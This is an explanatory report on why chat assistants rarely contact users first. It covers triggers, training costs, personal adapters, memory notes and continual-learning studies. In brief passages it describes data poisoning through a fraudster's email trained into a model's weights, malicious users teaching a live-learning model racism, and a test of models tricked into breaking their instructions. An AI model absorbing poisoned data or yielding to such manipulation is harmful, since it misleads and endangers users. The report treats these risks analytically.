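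So the model wrote the person's part instead of waiting for it, because the marker had assigned it that part. The researchers report that this works even when developers masked the user's tokens during chat training, and they suspect that the model retains some memory of what users tend to ask. When they extended the method to conversations of several turns, the smaller model sometimes slipped back into the assistant's role, and they had to add instructions to keep it playing the user.

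OverlapBot's history also suggests that ChatGPT did not have a strong habit of waiting. Kim and colleagues first built the bot on ChatGPT, with prompts that explained how overlapping should work, but they abandoned this version because it interrupted too often. When a user had typed "how about doing someth", it might supply "..ing fun?" The prompts may have contributed, since they asked for some overlap, but a model with a strong habit of waiting would more likely have interrupted too little.

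*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) comes closest to the situation of an always-on assistant. Its experiments ran agents in a continuous loop, with a memory and a way to message the operator but no task. The agents developed patterns of behaviour that recurred across models and runs. Because the loop triggered them, they stayed active without a request.

All three tests used models that are old by the standards of late 2026, and none had a model open a conversation with a real person. Still, the results all suggest that models stay silent because nothing triggers them, and that training mainly affects what they write once something does. Developers can supply a trigger without changing the template, because a harness can put a note and the date where the user's message would normally go, and the model will answer the note as it would answer a person.

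With that workaround, the model would probably write "How did it go?" on Wednesday, with the interview in its notes. It would probably write something on Thursday too, even with nothing new in its notes, because in training a user's turn nearly always led to a reply. A harness that calls a model unprompted therefore needs a *silence option*, which lets the model explicitly choose, at each call, to do and say nothing.

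## What retraining costs and why weights stay fixed in use

A note about Wednesday's interview is enough for one well-timed message. A friend would also know whether the man likes being asked about such things, how his last interview went, and that he never answers before ten in the morning. People pick this up over months. This suggests a second common explanation of why chat assistants don't write first:

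1. Contact worth having depends on learning about a person over time.
2. For a language model, learning means changing its weights.
3. Changing the weights is too expensive to do for each person.
4. So language models neither learn about people nor reach out to them.

The premises show only that models can't initiate contact *well*, since a reminder app initiates contact without learning anything. But a company that expects its product to send clumsy messages has a good reason not to build the feature. Whether the third premise is true depends on how large a change to the weights one has in mind. It sounds like the safest of the three because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

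### Three kinds of training

*Pre-training* comes first and teaches a model to predict the next token in a collection of text, typically between 1 and 20 trillion tokens according to Krishnamurthy. *Post-training* then uses chat training to turn the resulting base model into an assistant. *Fine-tuning* means further training a model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. The terms overlap, since much of post-training is fine-tuning. A law firm that trains a finished assistant on its own contracts is also fine-tuning it. The argument above depends on the difference between retraining, which produces a new general version for everyone, and adaptation, which is any cheaper change that fits a system to one person or task.

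Pre-training and fine-tuning change the weights in the same way. The software runs the model on a text and measures how badly it predicted the tokens chosen for training. It then works backwards through the network to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and moves each weight slightly to reduce it. Writing a reply only requires running the model. The software that serves the model leaves out the other steps, so the weights stay fixed during a chat. A provider could add those steps, but this would take more computation.

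### The price of a large run

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert the size of a training run into dollars. They wrote for Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that collects data on AI development. Their formula is:

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

An operation is one addition or multiplication. A GPU is a processor, such as Nvidia's H100, that does many operations at once. Its peak speed is the most operations it can do per second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice. The number 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Denain and Wu use a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, the figure for the H800, which is closely related to the H100. For most training they assume a utilisation of 15 to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour.

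With values near the middle of those ranges, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $253 million. At 25% utilisation, one GPU does about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour, so the run would take about 112 million GPU-hours at $2.25 each. A company with 100,000 GPUs would finish in 47 days. Across the full range of assumptions, the cost runs from $120 million to $562 million.

Some recent runs have been several times larger. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. With the same middle values, the formula gives 562 million GPU-hours and $1.26 billion. Epoch AI's own estimate is much lower, at 246 million GPU-hours and $490 million. Most of the gap comes from utilisation. To do that many operations in 246 million hours, the GPUs would have had to run at 57% of their peak, slightly above the 30 to 50% that Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives as typical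 for large runs. Denain and Wu chose a lower range because the H800 has slower connections than the H100. The estimates for Grok 4 rest largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as often vague.

The highest estimate so far is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to a December 2026 note by the research and statistics website Our World in Data. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas for this training run, which it called its largest, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. The formula gives a cost of $2.4 billion at 25% utilisation and $1.2 billion at 50%. These figures are rough because OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's newer Grace Blackwell hardware, which is faster than the H800 and costs more per hour. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) reports plans to bring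 400,000 GPUs online for later work.

This growth was foreseeable by 2024, when Cottier, Rahman and colleagues found in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* that the cost of the largest final training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They projected runs of more than a billion dollars by 2027. Their main method counted wear on owned hardware plus electricity. Using rental prices, as the formula does, gave estimates about twice as high on average, so Astra's cost by their main method may be closer to one billion dollars than two.

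### What the final run leaves out

All these figures are for the final run, the one that produces the model a company releases. Before it, developers run experiments at smaller scales, have models generate training data, and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' spending on computing for research and development went to final runs:

| Company and period | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs |
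|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese companies, disclosed their spending when they went public. OpenAI's total is less certain. Press reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research spending for 2024. MiniMax's share is higher largely because of its Hailuo video models, and without them the share drops to 12.2%. GPUs sit idle more often during experiments, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending.

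Salaries add to the cost. Cottier and colleagues estimated that research staff accounted for 29 to 49% of the development cost of GPT-3, GPT-4 and two other models, while energy accounted for only 2 to 6%.

So a new general version costs several times as much as its final training run, and companies' budgets reflect this. Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on all computing and infrastructure, including the computing used to serve customers, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

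Most of the $253 million spent on training pays for language, general knowledge and the discovery of methods that work. An update for one person can build on all of these by starting from an existing model. Premise 3 would clearly be true if changing the weights meant retraining, because nobody will spend that much to teach a model about one man's interview on Wednesday.

### The price of a small update

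A standard rule, which Epoch AI also uses, estimates the operations needed to train a language model:

operations = 6 × weights × tokens × passes through the text

To process one token, the network does about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards to find each weight's share of the error takes about four more per weight. Some models use only part of their weights for each token, so only those weights count.

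Training a model with 100 billion active weights once on a million tokens of one person's text takes 6 × 10¹⁷ operations. At the same utilisation as before, this takes about 40 minutes on a single GPU and costs $1.52 at $2.25 an hour. The large run in the first example costs as much as 167 million such updates.

A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words. Someone who writes 1,500 words a day to an assistant would need about 500 days to write that much, and a month of their messages would cost nine cents to train on.

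The calculation leaves out a good deal:

- *Memory.* No single GPU could do the job. A common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 1.6 terabytes for 100 billion weights, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes. Twenty of them could hold the model and would finish in about two minutes, but loading it could easily take longer than that.
- *Preparation.* Chat training usually ignores the user's tokens, and the facts about a person are mostly in those tokens. A developer would have to change this or turn "I have an interview on Wednesday" into practice questions and answers, which another model has to write.
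- *Repetition.* One pass is often too few for a model to learn a fact reliably. Developers may also mix in older material so that the model doesn't lose what it knew.
- *Rewards.* If the developer wants to teach the model when to write by rewarding good attempts, it first has to generate the attempts. Denain and Wu assume much lower utilisation for this kind of training. At 5%, the same number of operations would cost $7.58.

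If all this made the update twenty times as expensive, it would cost about $30. A company could afford that once a year or so for a subscriber who pays $20 a month, but offering it to everyone would be harder. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) says that OpenAI serves around one billion people and has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. One $30 update for each of them would use $30 billion of that, while the bare $1.52 version would use $1.5 billion.

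Premise 3 is therefore false, as a claim about the price of training, for a small update to one person's model. For a billion people's models, it is at best partly true, depending on how often the company updates them and how much preparation each update needs. The better reasons for leaving weights fixed concern what happens after training.

### A private copy for everyone

If the developer changes all the weights for one person, it has to store a separate copy of the model for that person. At two bytes per weight, a model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes. If storage costs two cents per gigabyte a month, keeping one person's copy costs $4 a month, which is more than the bare training cost. A billion copies would take up 200 million terabytes.

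Running the copies is a bigger problem. A private copy can be expensive to run even if it was cheap to train, because different people's conversations can be batched only when everyone shares the same weights. To produce the next token, the processors have to read the weights from memory, but one reading serves the whole batch. Suppose each reading takes 15 milliseconds and 50 people are waiting for replies. With shared weights, each reading produces one token for each person, for a total of about 3,300 tokens a second. With 50 private copies, the same 50 tokens take 50 readings, and total output falls to about 67 tokens a second. The real difference is somewhat smaller, because the processors also have to read each conversation's saved results in either case.

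Fifty copies would also need 10 terabytes of GPU memory, so a provider would keep most of them on disk and load each one when needed. At 10 gigabytes a second, a 200-gigabyte copy takes 20 seconds to load. That delay would annoy a person who has just asked a question. It hardly matters for a message that nobody is waiting for, though the expense still does. If the harness called the model every hour to check whether anything needed doing, it would load the copy 24 times a day and occupy the machines for a total of eight minutes, and the checks would usually produce no message.

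A developer can avoid most of these costs by leaving the shared weights unchanged and storing a small add-on for each person instead of a full copy of the model.

### Tests that no longer apply

Before a company releases a model, it tests what the model can do and how it behaves when people try to misuse it. Customers then check that their software works with it. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-Cell Learning* that the main cost of updating a model already in use is "not GPU time; it is loss of certification". They say that a test report, a safety review and an outside approval all refer to one exact file. Ordinary fine-tuning produces a different file, so the operator has to rebuild all of this evidence.

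A rough calculation supports them on cost. Suppose an automatic test suite has 10,000 questions and the answers average 1,000 tokens. Anthropic charges $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, so running the suite once would cost $200, more than a hundred times the cost of the update itself. A provider would pay less than its own list price and could use a shorter suite for small changes. But it could not repeat for each customer a safety review in which human experts spend days trying to make the model misbehave.

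Liu and colleagues propose a way to keep the certified file. To save space, developers often release models with each weight rounded to one of 16 levels. Suppose three neighbouring levels are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. Any value between 0.15 and 0.25 rounds to 0.20. Training that moves a weight from 0.20 to 0.23 can change the model's behaviour, but the weight still rounds to 0.20. Their method keeps every change small enough that the weight rounds to its original level, and stores the changes in a separate file. An operator can subtract them to get back the released model exactly. In their largest test, on a model with 27 billion weights, they constrained roughly 24 billion weights in this way, and all of those rounded back to their original values.

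The gaps fill up after a number of updates, and the operator then has to issue a new file with new levels. More importantly, the updated model behaves differently from the one that passed the tests. Liu and colleagues say this explicitly and do not claim that the original test results carry over. The man with the interview would be talking to the updated model, while the certificate would apply to the one the operator could restore. Their method is valuable because it lets the operator reliably restore the earlier model if an update goes wrong, but somebody still has to notice the problem.

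One could object that notes also change a model's behaviour, yet nobody repeats a safety review whenever an assistant writes down a new fact about its user. If untested notes are acceptable, it seems odd to rule out untested weights. The objection has some force, since a company could test the updating procedure on a few thousand sample customers, much as it now tests a fixed model on sample conversations, and then apply the procedure to everyone.

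Still, a fixed model reads a note with weights that the company has tested on many other texts, including hostile ones, while an update can change how the model handles everything, including requests unrelated to the person's text. If updating damaged one model in 100,000, a test on 5,000 customers would probably find nothing, but 10,000 people in a billion would have a damaged assistant. In a product that contacts people first, such an assistant could do harm before anyone had asked it anything.

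### Forgetting, poisoned data and privacy

Training on new text can make a model worse at things it could do before, which researchers call forgetting. Krishnamurthy says the aim of learning after release is to take in new information without weakening the model's earlier training in how to behave. For an assistant that writes first, this training would include what to keep confidential and when to leave people alone. If a personal update weakened it, the model might have more information about the man but be more likely to disclose it or to message him when it shouldn't.

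The text may also be false or malicious. An assistant that reads email may read a fraudster's claim that the user's landlord has a new bank account. If the developer trains the model on the inbox every night, the false account number may end up in the weights. It could do the same damage in the assistant's notes, but a person can find the line there and delete it. The weights contain no such line, because training spreads the effect of a sentence over a very large number of them. The operator can withdraw the whole update, as in Liu and colleagues' method, but this also removes everything true that the model learned from it.

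Deletion for privacy runs into the same difficulty. If the man asks the company to forget the interview, it can delete his messages at once, but to remove their effect on his copy it has to go back to an earlier version and retrain without them. Training one shared model on everyone's messages would save storage and keep the batches together, but it would make the privacy problem much worse, because the model might repeat one customer's medical history to another. A malicious customer could also affect what the model writes to all the others. A private copy avoids the leak between customers, but it is one more file full of personal information for the company to protect, and the user cannot read it as he could a page of notes.

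A company could train a model on one person despite these problems, but it would need a substantial benefit to justify doing so. A version of premise 3 therefore still holds: although the training is cheap, running, checking and correcting a different model for each customer is expensive.

### A new version every two months

A model's weights stay fixed while people use it, but products soon move to new weights. The leading companies now release a new version roughly every two months. In early September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all released new models within 72 hours, according to *AI Watch* (2026) from The CODEW, a technology blog. Anthropic's was Claude Fable 5.1. *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026), in Fortune, reported that the company replaced it with Fable 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and by 17 November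 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* already listed a test of GPT-6.2 Astra.

Developers almost certainly don't repeat all of pre-training for each update. Companies say little about how they make these updates, but a developer can take an existing base model and improve only the later stages of training. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's 2024 spending assumed that the company's reasoning models took between 1% and 30% of the computing used for their base models. Even a new main version doesn't have to involve a larger training run. Epoch AI argues that GPT-5's final run used less computing than GPT-4.5's, though GPT-5 probably used more in total when experiments are included.

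Frequent releases don't adapt a model to individual customers, because every customer gets the same new weights. They also make personal training more expensive. A set of changes made for Fable 5.1 will not generally fit Fable 5.2, whose weights have different values, so the company would have to retrain each customer's copy about six times a year. For a customer with a million tokens of text, the computation alone would cost about $9 a year. The company would also have to repeat the storage, preparation and testing each time.

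To repeat the training, the company would also have to keep the person's text. But if it has the text, it can include it in a call to the model without changing the weights. Reading a token takes about two operations per weight, while training on it takes about six, so reading all million tokens in every call would take more computation than one round of training after about three calls. A harness seldom needs to include all the text, since a line or two from an old conversation is often enough.

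## Learning about a person without retraining

Suppose the man with the interview tells his assistant, "Do not write to me before ten." If learning means changing weights, as the argument in the previous section assumes, a model with fixed weights cannot learn this. But the man only wants the assistant to leave him alone in the mornings from now on. One stored sentence can achieve that, and a developer could also use several other methods:

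| Where the lesson goes | What "not before ten" becomes | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Notes in the context | A sentence the model reads at every call | Delete the sentence |
| A store that the harness searches | A sentence the model reads if a search finds it | Find the sentence and delete it |
| An evolving prompt | Part of some instructions that a model keeps rewriting | Edit the instructions, and check them after the next rewrite |
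| A small adapter | A few million numbers added to the shared weights | Remove or retrain the whole adapter |
| Weight changes during use | Slight changes to many weights while the product is running | Return to an earlier version |
| Online reinforcement learning | A lower probability of writing early, after bad reactions to early messages | Reward early messages until the habit changes |

Online reinforcement learning is one way of changing weights during use. It has its own row because the model learns from people's reactions, so nobody has to state the rule.

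For a rule this simple, ordinary code might be better than any of these. The harness could hold every message until ten, and the model couldn't break the rule. But the man would probably want to hear at eight that his nine o'clock train isn't running, and the code would hold that message too. Exceptions like this are the reason to let a model apply the rule.

### Notes and searches

If the system keeps notes, the harness adds the sentence and the current time to the context of every call, which makes the model more likely to stay silent at eight in the morning. The notes still work after the company replaces the model.

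Keeping good notes about a person is harder than using them. OpenAI compares an earlier version of ChatGPT's memory to a person who took a few notes and forgot everything else, and says that saved memories went out of date. In April 2025 it introduced "dreaming", a background process that uses past chats to revise what the system remembers. Gangwar (2026) reports in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* that a newer version updates memories as time passes. These updates matter for an assistant that writes first, because a memory such as "has an interview on Wednesday" is out of date by Thursday.

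If the notes no longer fit in the context, the harness can keep them in a store and search it. A common method converts each note into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The harness converts the current situation the same way and gives the model the few notes that match best. This works well for a question such as "When is my interview?" But if the recruiter emails at eight and asks the man to bring a portfolio, a search based on that email will find notes about the interview and may well miss the one about mornings. That note has little in common with the email.

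Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, found that current memory systems have difficulty with this kind of preference. They simulated four users, each with 14 preferences about how an assistant should behave, including whether it should contact them unprompted. Each user went through 99 sessions over four simulated months and revealed preferences only by reacting to what the assistant did. Across four models, three retrieval-based memory systems did no better than no memory. A file of notes helped, but the models applied preferences in situations where they didn't apply. The right behaviour differed between work and private life in 18 of the 56 combinations of user and preference.

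The man's rule is easier because he stated it outright, but Li and colleagues found that models had trouble overriding their default behavior even when the correct preference was available. The assistant might therefore write to him at eight even with the note in its context.

### A small add-on to the weights

*Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, changes a model's behaviour without replacing its weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *LoRA*. Most of a model's weights are in large tables of numbers called matrices. At many points in the network, the software multiplies a list of incoming numbers, *x*, by a matrix, *W*, to get a new list, *h*. LoRA keeps *W* fixed and adds a correction:

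*h* = *Wx* + *BAx*

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, where *r*, called the rank, is small. When *r* is 1, *B* is a single column and *A* is a single row. Their product is a table as large as *W*, and each entry is a number from the column multiplied by a number from the row. The correction can therefore affect every entry in *W*, but only in a simple pattern. With a higher rank, the correction is the sum of *r* such patterns. Training adjusts only *A* and *B*, and *B* starts at zero so that the adapter has no effect at first.

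A 12,288 by 12,288 matrix in GPT-3 contains about 151 million numbers, but a rank-4 correction to it needs only 98,304. By adapting two kinds of matrix with such corrections, Hu and colleagues reduced the storage needed for each version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred versions would take up about 354 gigabytes, including the shared model, instead of 35 terabytes. At two cents per gigabyte a month, storing one person's adapter would cost less than a tenth of a cent a month. A server can also read *W* once for several people's requests and compute *BAx* separately for each person.

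*SPRInG* (2026) describes a system with a rank-8 adapter of about 6.2 megabytes per user and 0.3 megabytes of stored text. Even this may be more than a person needs. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a personal adapter is specific to its user. They trained separate adapters for many users and found that a small set of shared patterns, using 0.8% of the available dimensions, captured 54 to 68% of the changes in other users' adapters. They then built a system that relies mostly on shared parts and gives each user eight adjustable numbers, compared with 4.19 million in a private adapter. The smaller version did better on all 12 measures across six tasks, which covered classification, rating prediction and writing in a user's style. None of the tasks involved choosing when to contact someone.

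Storage is therefore no great obstacle to personal weights. A bigger problem is what an adapter learns from a person's text. In *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, Deng (2026) compared adapters with retrieval. On stories by 50 writers, a personal adapter raised the average log-probability of the writer's next token by 0.473, which is about 1.6 times the former probability. Retrieval raised it by only 0.060. Retrieval did much better on questions about facts that 50 invented users had never mentioned, such as a peanut allergy. It correctly said that the subject hadn't come up 99.0% of the time, compared with 8.7% for the adapter. Giving the adapter the retrieval system's instruction to admit ignorance raised its score to 53.3%.

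Retrieval answered only 35.3% of the questions about facts that were in the history. But an assistant that misses a fact will usually stay silent or send a dull message, while one that invents a fact could ask about an interview that never existed. The adapter's advantage in style also almost disappeared when Deng repeated the test on another model, Llama-3.1-8B.

Li (2026) argues in *User as Engram* that models with personal adapters can usually repeat a fact but reason with it poorly. If a developer does train "not before ten" into an adapter, the model might correctly answer "When may I write to him?" and still send a message at eight, because that call doesn't include the question. Li also found that a personal adapter more than tripled a small test model's average prediction error on text unrelated to the user. The damage was much less visible in models with chat training.

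Li instead writes each fact into a lookup table inside the model, which the model uses only when particular words appear. This takes about 88 kilobytes per user and leaves predictions for other text practically unchanged. A second adapter, shared by all users, enables the model to reason with the facts. The method suits "my cardiologist is Dr. Vasquez", one of Li's examples, better than a rule about mornings, which has no obvious words to trigger the lookup. It also requires a model built with such a table.

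### Eight methods on the same tests

If a company retrains an adapter once a month, the weights stay fixed between updates. A product could instead change its weights after every user reaction. The company would then have to retest the model constantly, and as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out, malicious users could easily teach such a model to be racist.

Changing a model's weights doesn't guarantee that it will retain what it learns. In-place test-time training, for example, adjusts some weights while the model reads an input and then resets them. Whatever the model learned from the man's sentence would be gone by the next morning, but a written note would still be there.

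*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares this method with seven others. All eight began with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and updated it in stages:

| Family | Methods | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | GEPA, ACE | Instructions, or a "playbook" of lessons, in ordinary language |
| Supervised training | SFT, SDFT | All the weights, using example answers |
| Online reinforcement learning | GRPO, SDPO | All the weights, using scores for the model's own attempts |
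| Context compression | Cartridges, in-place test-time training | A compact set of saved keys and values, or temporary changes to some weights |

GEPA has a model examine its results, propose new instructions and keep the versions that score best. ACE adds, keeps or drops separate playbook items. In this study, SDFT used self-distillation, with the model from the previous stage as the teacher, so training on new material also pulled the model towards its earlier behaviour.

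In the first experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, then biology. The researchers wanted to measure severe cases of forgetting, known as *catastrophic forgetting*. After each stage they tested the model on all three subjects and put the scores in a forgetting matrix. Here is one with invented percentages:

| After training on | Tools | Finance | Biology |
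|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Tools | 60 | 22 | 30 |
| Finance | 55 | 55 | 28 |
| Biology | 50 | 35 | 45 |

If *R*ᵢ,ⱼ is the score on subject *j* after stage *i*, and there are *K* stages, backward transfer is

BWT = average of (*R*ₖ,ⱼ at the end, *k* = *K*) − (*R*ⱼ,ⱼ just after learning *j*), over all subjects *j* before the last

In the example, tools fell from 60 to 50 and finance from 55 to 35, so backward transfer averages −15 points. A similar measure, forward transfer, compares the score on a subject just before its own stage with the original score. Finance had risen by 2 points before its stage and biology had fallen by 2 before its own, so forward transfer averages zero.

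In the real experiment, GEPA's finance score rose by almost 40% during the finance stage, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. ACE showed the same pattern but was a little steadier. SDFT was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. Context compression learned little and forgot little.

GEPA never changed any weights, but it still forgot because each stage rewrote the instructions to suit the current task. If a company continually rewrote its assistant's prompt to get more tasks done, the line about ten o'clock could disappear in the same way. Adding notes to a list without rewriting the old ones avoids this, but the list gets longer and the notes may contradict each other.

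People's preferences also change. The man might start a new job and want his messages at seven. The second experiment tested something similar, using facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. At each of three stages, the researchers gave a method 500 changed facts and tested it on changed facts and on 50 that had stayed the same. They scored its answers from 0 to 1 by how much their wording overlapped with that of the correct answers.

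GEPA reached the highest scores on changed facts, up to 0.24, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT learned few of the changes, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO best balanced learning changed facts with retaining unchanged ones. It gained 6.2 points on changed facts at the second stage, the largest gain of any method that trained the weights, without a matching loss on unchanged facts.

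The results are less extreme on a cleaner version of the test. Many Wikipedia edits only change formatting, so the researchers removed these and gave partial credit for partly correct answers. On this version, SDFT did not harm unchanged facts, but it still failed to learn the new ones. GRPO and SDPO both reached about 0.22 on changed facts at the final stage, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. Online reinforcement learning still looks like the best way to train in a changed fact, but its advantage is small, and a note saying "now seven, not ten" would be simpler.

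GRPO did badly when the feedback was unreliable. In the third experiment, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020 and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Prices depend on much besides the report, so a sensible prediction often turns out wrong. GRPO's accuracy fell on both past and future years, while SDFT's accuracy on later years rose from about 50% to about 62%. Each year's test had only 50 reports, so differences of a few points mean little.

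The way GRPO works explains this weakness. The model makes eight attempts at the same prompt, and each attempt gets a score relative to the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets a score of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Training then makes the successful answers more likely, even if they are bad answers that succeeded by luck. Reactions to messages are similarly unreliable. When the man ignores a message at nine, he may be annoyed or in the shower.

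Both prompting and training helped in the last experiment, which used chains of tasks in web apps, such as creating an email label, renaming it and then applying it. Prompting a larger Qwen model with a playbook raised its success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training the small model on a stronger model's successful attempts raised its success rate from zero to 40.0%, though it completed only 6.7% of ten-step chains.

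The researchers conclude that prompting alone is not enough in most of these settings and that models need "actual learning". That conclusion is reasonable for new skills, at least in a model of this size. But none of the eight methods stores each fact as a note and looks it up later, so the study gives little reason to train a model to learn when one man wants his messages.

### Stored rules and live training

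A store of notes can also improve a model's work on difficult tasks. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested this in *Learning on the Job*, using a memory system made by their employer, The Memory Company. Their agents helped simulated bank customers with 97 tasks and could search about 700 policy documents. After each conversation, the agent wrote a rule in the form "when this happens, then do that". The man's rule might become "when it is before ten and the matter can wait, then hold the message".

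Each agent attempted every task four times, with new conversations each time. Some agents learned only whether they had succeeded. Others also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. Their average success rates were:

| Model | No memory | Success or failure only | Correct actions after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% |

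With corrections, Mistral Large went from solving 9 tasks on the first attempt to 23 on the fourth, without any change to its weights. Rules written by one model also helped the other. Mistral succeeded 28.9% of the time with Claude's rules, more often than with its own.

The agents repeated tasks after seeing the right actions for them, so a large improvement is perhaps unsurprising. Tablan and colleagues reply that the customers behaved differently each time and that an agent had to recognise when a rule applied. They didn't test unfamiliar kinds of task, and their feedback was always correct. Even so, the results contradict the claim that learning requires new weights. Notes have limits, though, since Mistral still failed 74 of the 97 tasks on its fourth attempt.

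Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite in *CLaaS*, short for "continual learning as a service". A program sends messages to their system as it would to any chat model. The system saves each exchange with a score, trains an adapter on a second processor, and loads the updated adapter into the model while people are using it. An ordinary GRPO update needs several attempts at the same situation, but nobody can send the man eight different messages at eight o'clock and compare his reactions. CLaaS therefore uses methods that learn from one attempt, and it reuses each saved exchange in several updates.

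One test used 100 scenarios in which another model tried to trick Qwen3-8B into breaking its instructions. The original model resisted 27.2% of the time, and adding feedback from earlier attacks to its context lowered that slightly, to 24.1%. Three training methods raised it to 43.9%, 49.0% and 75.2%. The best used self-distillation, in which a copy of the model receives the feedback and the main model is trained to answer as the copy would. It also forgot roughly half as much as the version that kept feedback in its context. Without reusing old exchanges, so that each one served for a single update, the best method reached only 45.3%.

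This is good evidence that training can teach a small model something that many examples in its context cannot. But following instructions reliably is a general skill. A model that had it would be better at keeping to the man's rule, including when the sender of an email falsely claims that an immediate reply is required. The company could teach that skill once, in the shared weights, and keep "not before ten" in a note. Li similarly separates a user's facts from the ability to reason with them.

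Teaching the assistant the rule through live training would be much slower than saving it in a one-sentence note. CLaaS waits for at least 32 saved examples before it starts training. If the assistant sent one unwanted message every morning, and each supplied one example, the man would get a month of early messages before the first update.

So premise 2 is false for most of what an assistant has to know about a person. *Prosaic Continual Learning* makes the broader claim that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, though the essay's author admits to not having done a thorough literature review. The claim seems right for facts and stated wishes. The evidence is less clear for habits and tastes that a person can't easily describe, such as which jokes they find tiresome, and some training may turn out to be worthwhile there.

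### Learning without contact, and contact without learning

Premise 1, that contact worth having depends on learning, is more plausible. To see what learning contributes, one can vary it separately from the trigger:

| | Only the user's messages cause a call | A timer also causes calls |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, with notes | Remembers the interview but waits for the man to write | Can ask about the interview on Wednesday evening |
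| Weights that change after every conversation | Answers better each time but still waits | Can ask about the interview, perhaps with better judgement |

The system at the bottom left already exists in rough form. CLaaS, as Fallah and colleagues describe it, learns from its conversations but uses an ordinary chat interface. Its training program can run while nobody is writing, so unlike a plain chat model, it can change between messages. The man still receives no message, because the training only produces new weights. A developer could have the harness call the model after every update and forward its output, but the end of the update would then be a trigger, and the system would belong in the right-hand column.

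The system at the top right can write first even though its weights never change. It doesn't need the notes to do so either. With only a clock and a fixed prompt, it could ask "Anything I can help with today?" every morning at eight. That would count as contact under this report's definition, though not many people would want it.

Learning about a person could give such messages a better topic, because the assistant knows about the interview, and a better time, because it knows about the mornings. It could also help a model make better use of a timer that the harness provides, but it cannot supply the timer. It is still uncertain how much the messages would improve. Li, Chen and colleagues come closest to testing this, since unprompted contact is one of their 14 preferences. The memory systems they tried brought only limited gains.

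The assistant can learn some of what it needs only by contacting the man first. He can state his rule about mornings in advance, but he may not know whether he wants a question about the interview until he gets one. A system that only answers gets no data on how he reacts to messages he didn't ask for, however quickly it learns.

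## Starting a model by clock, event or its own timer

To ask the man about his interview on Wednesday evening, the assistant's harness has to call the model on Wednesday evening. A developer can arrange this in four ways, which differ in how much they leave to the model:

| Trigger | What fixes the moment of the call | What the model settles |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule | A time the user chose in advance | The wording, and sometimes whether to send anything |
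| Event | Something that happens outside, such as a new email | What to do about it |
| Heartbeat | A regular interval the developer chose | Whether anything needs doing, and what |
| Self-set timer | The model's output in an earlier call | All of this, and when to look again |

### Schedules

A user can ask ChatGPT to check the trains every weekday at eight. The harness stores the request and the time, and at eight it gives the model the request in place of a user's message. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, paid plans allow exact times and up to one run an hour, while free accounts get at most one run a day, in a loose window such as the morning. The windows probably help OpenAI spread the load, since many people would otherwise choose exactly eight.

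A schedule only works if someone thinks to set it. The man could schedule a message for Wednesday evening asking how his interview went, but hardly anyone would, and the question would mean little to him because he had arranged it himself. Sometimes the company sets the schedule instead. For example, connecting a bank account to ChatGPT may create a weekly finances update that the user never requested.

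A scheduled run can also end without a message. OpenAI gives the example of a user who writes, "Let me know when my package is delivered." ChatGPT turns this into an hourly check of the user's Gmail, so a request about an event runs on a clock. If the package takes three days, the model runs 72 times to produce one message. Each run can use what earlier runs found, and the task can stop itself once the package has arrived. OpenAI warns that a run may count against the user's allowance even if it posts nothing, because the model has still done the processing.

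### Events

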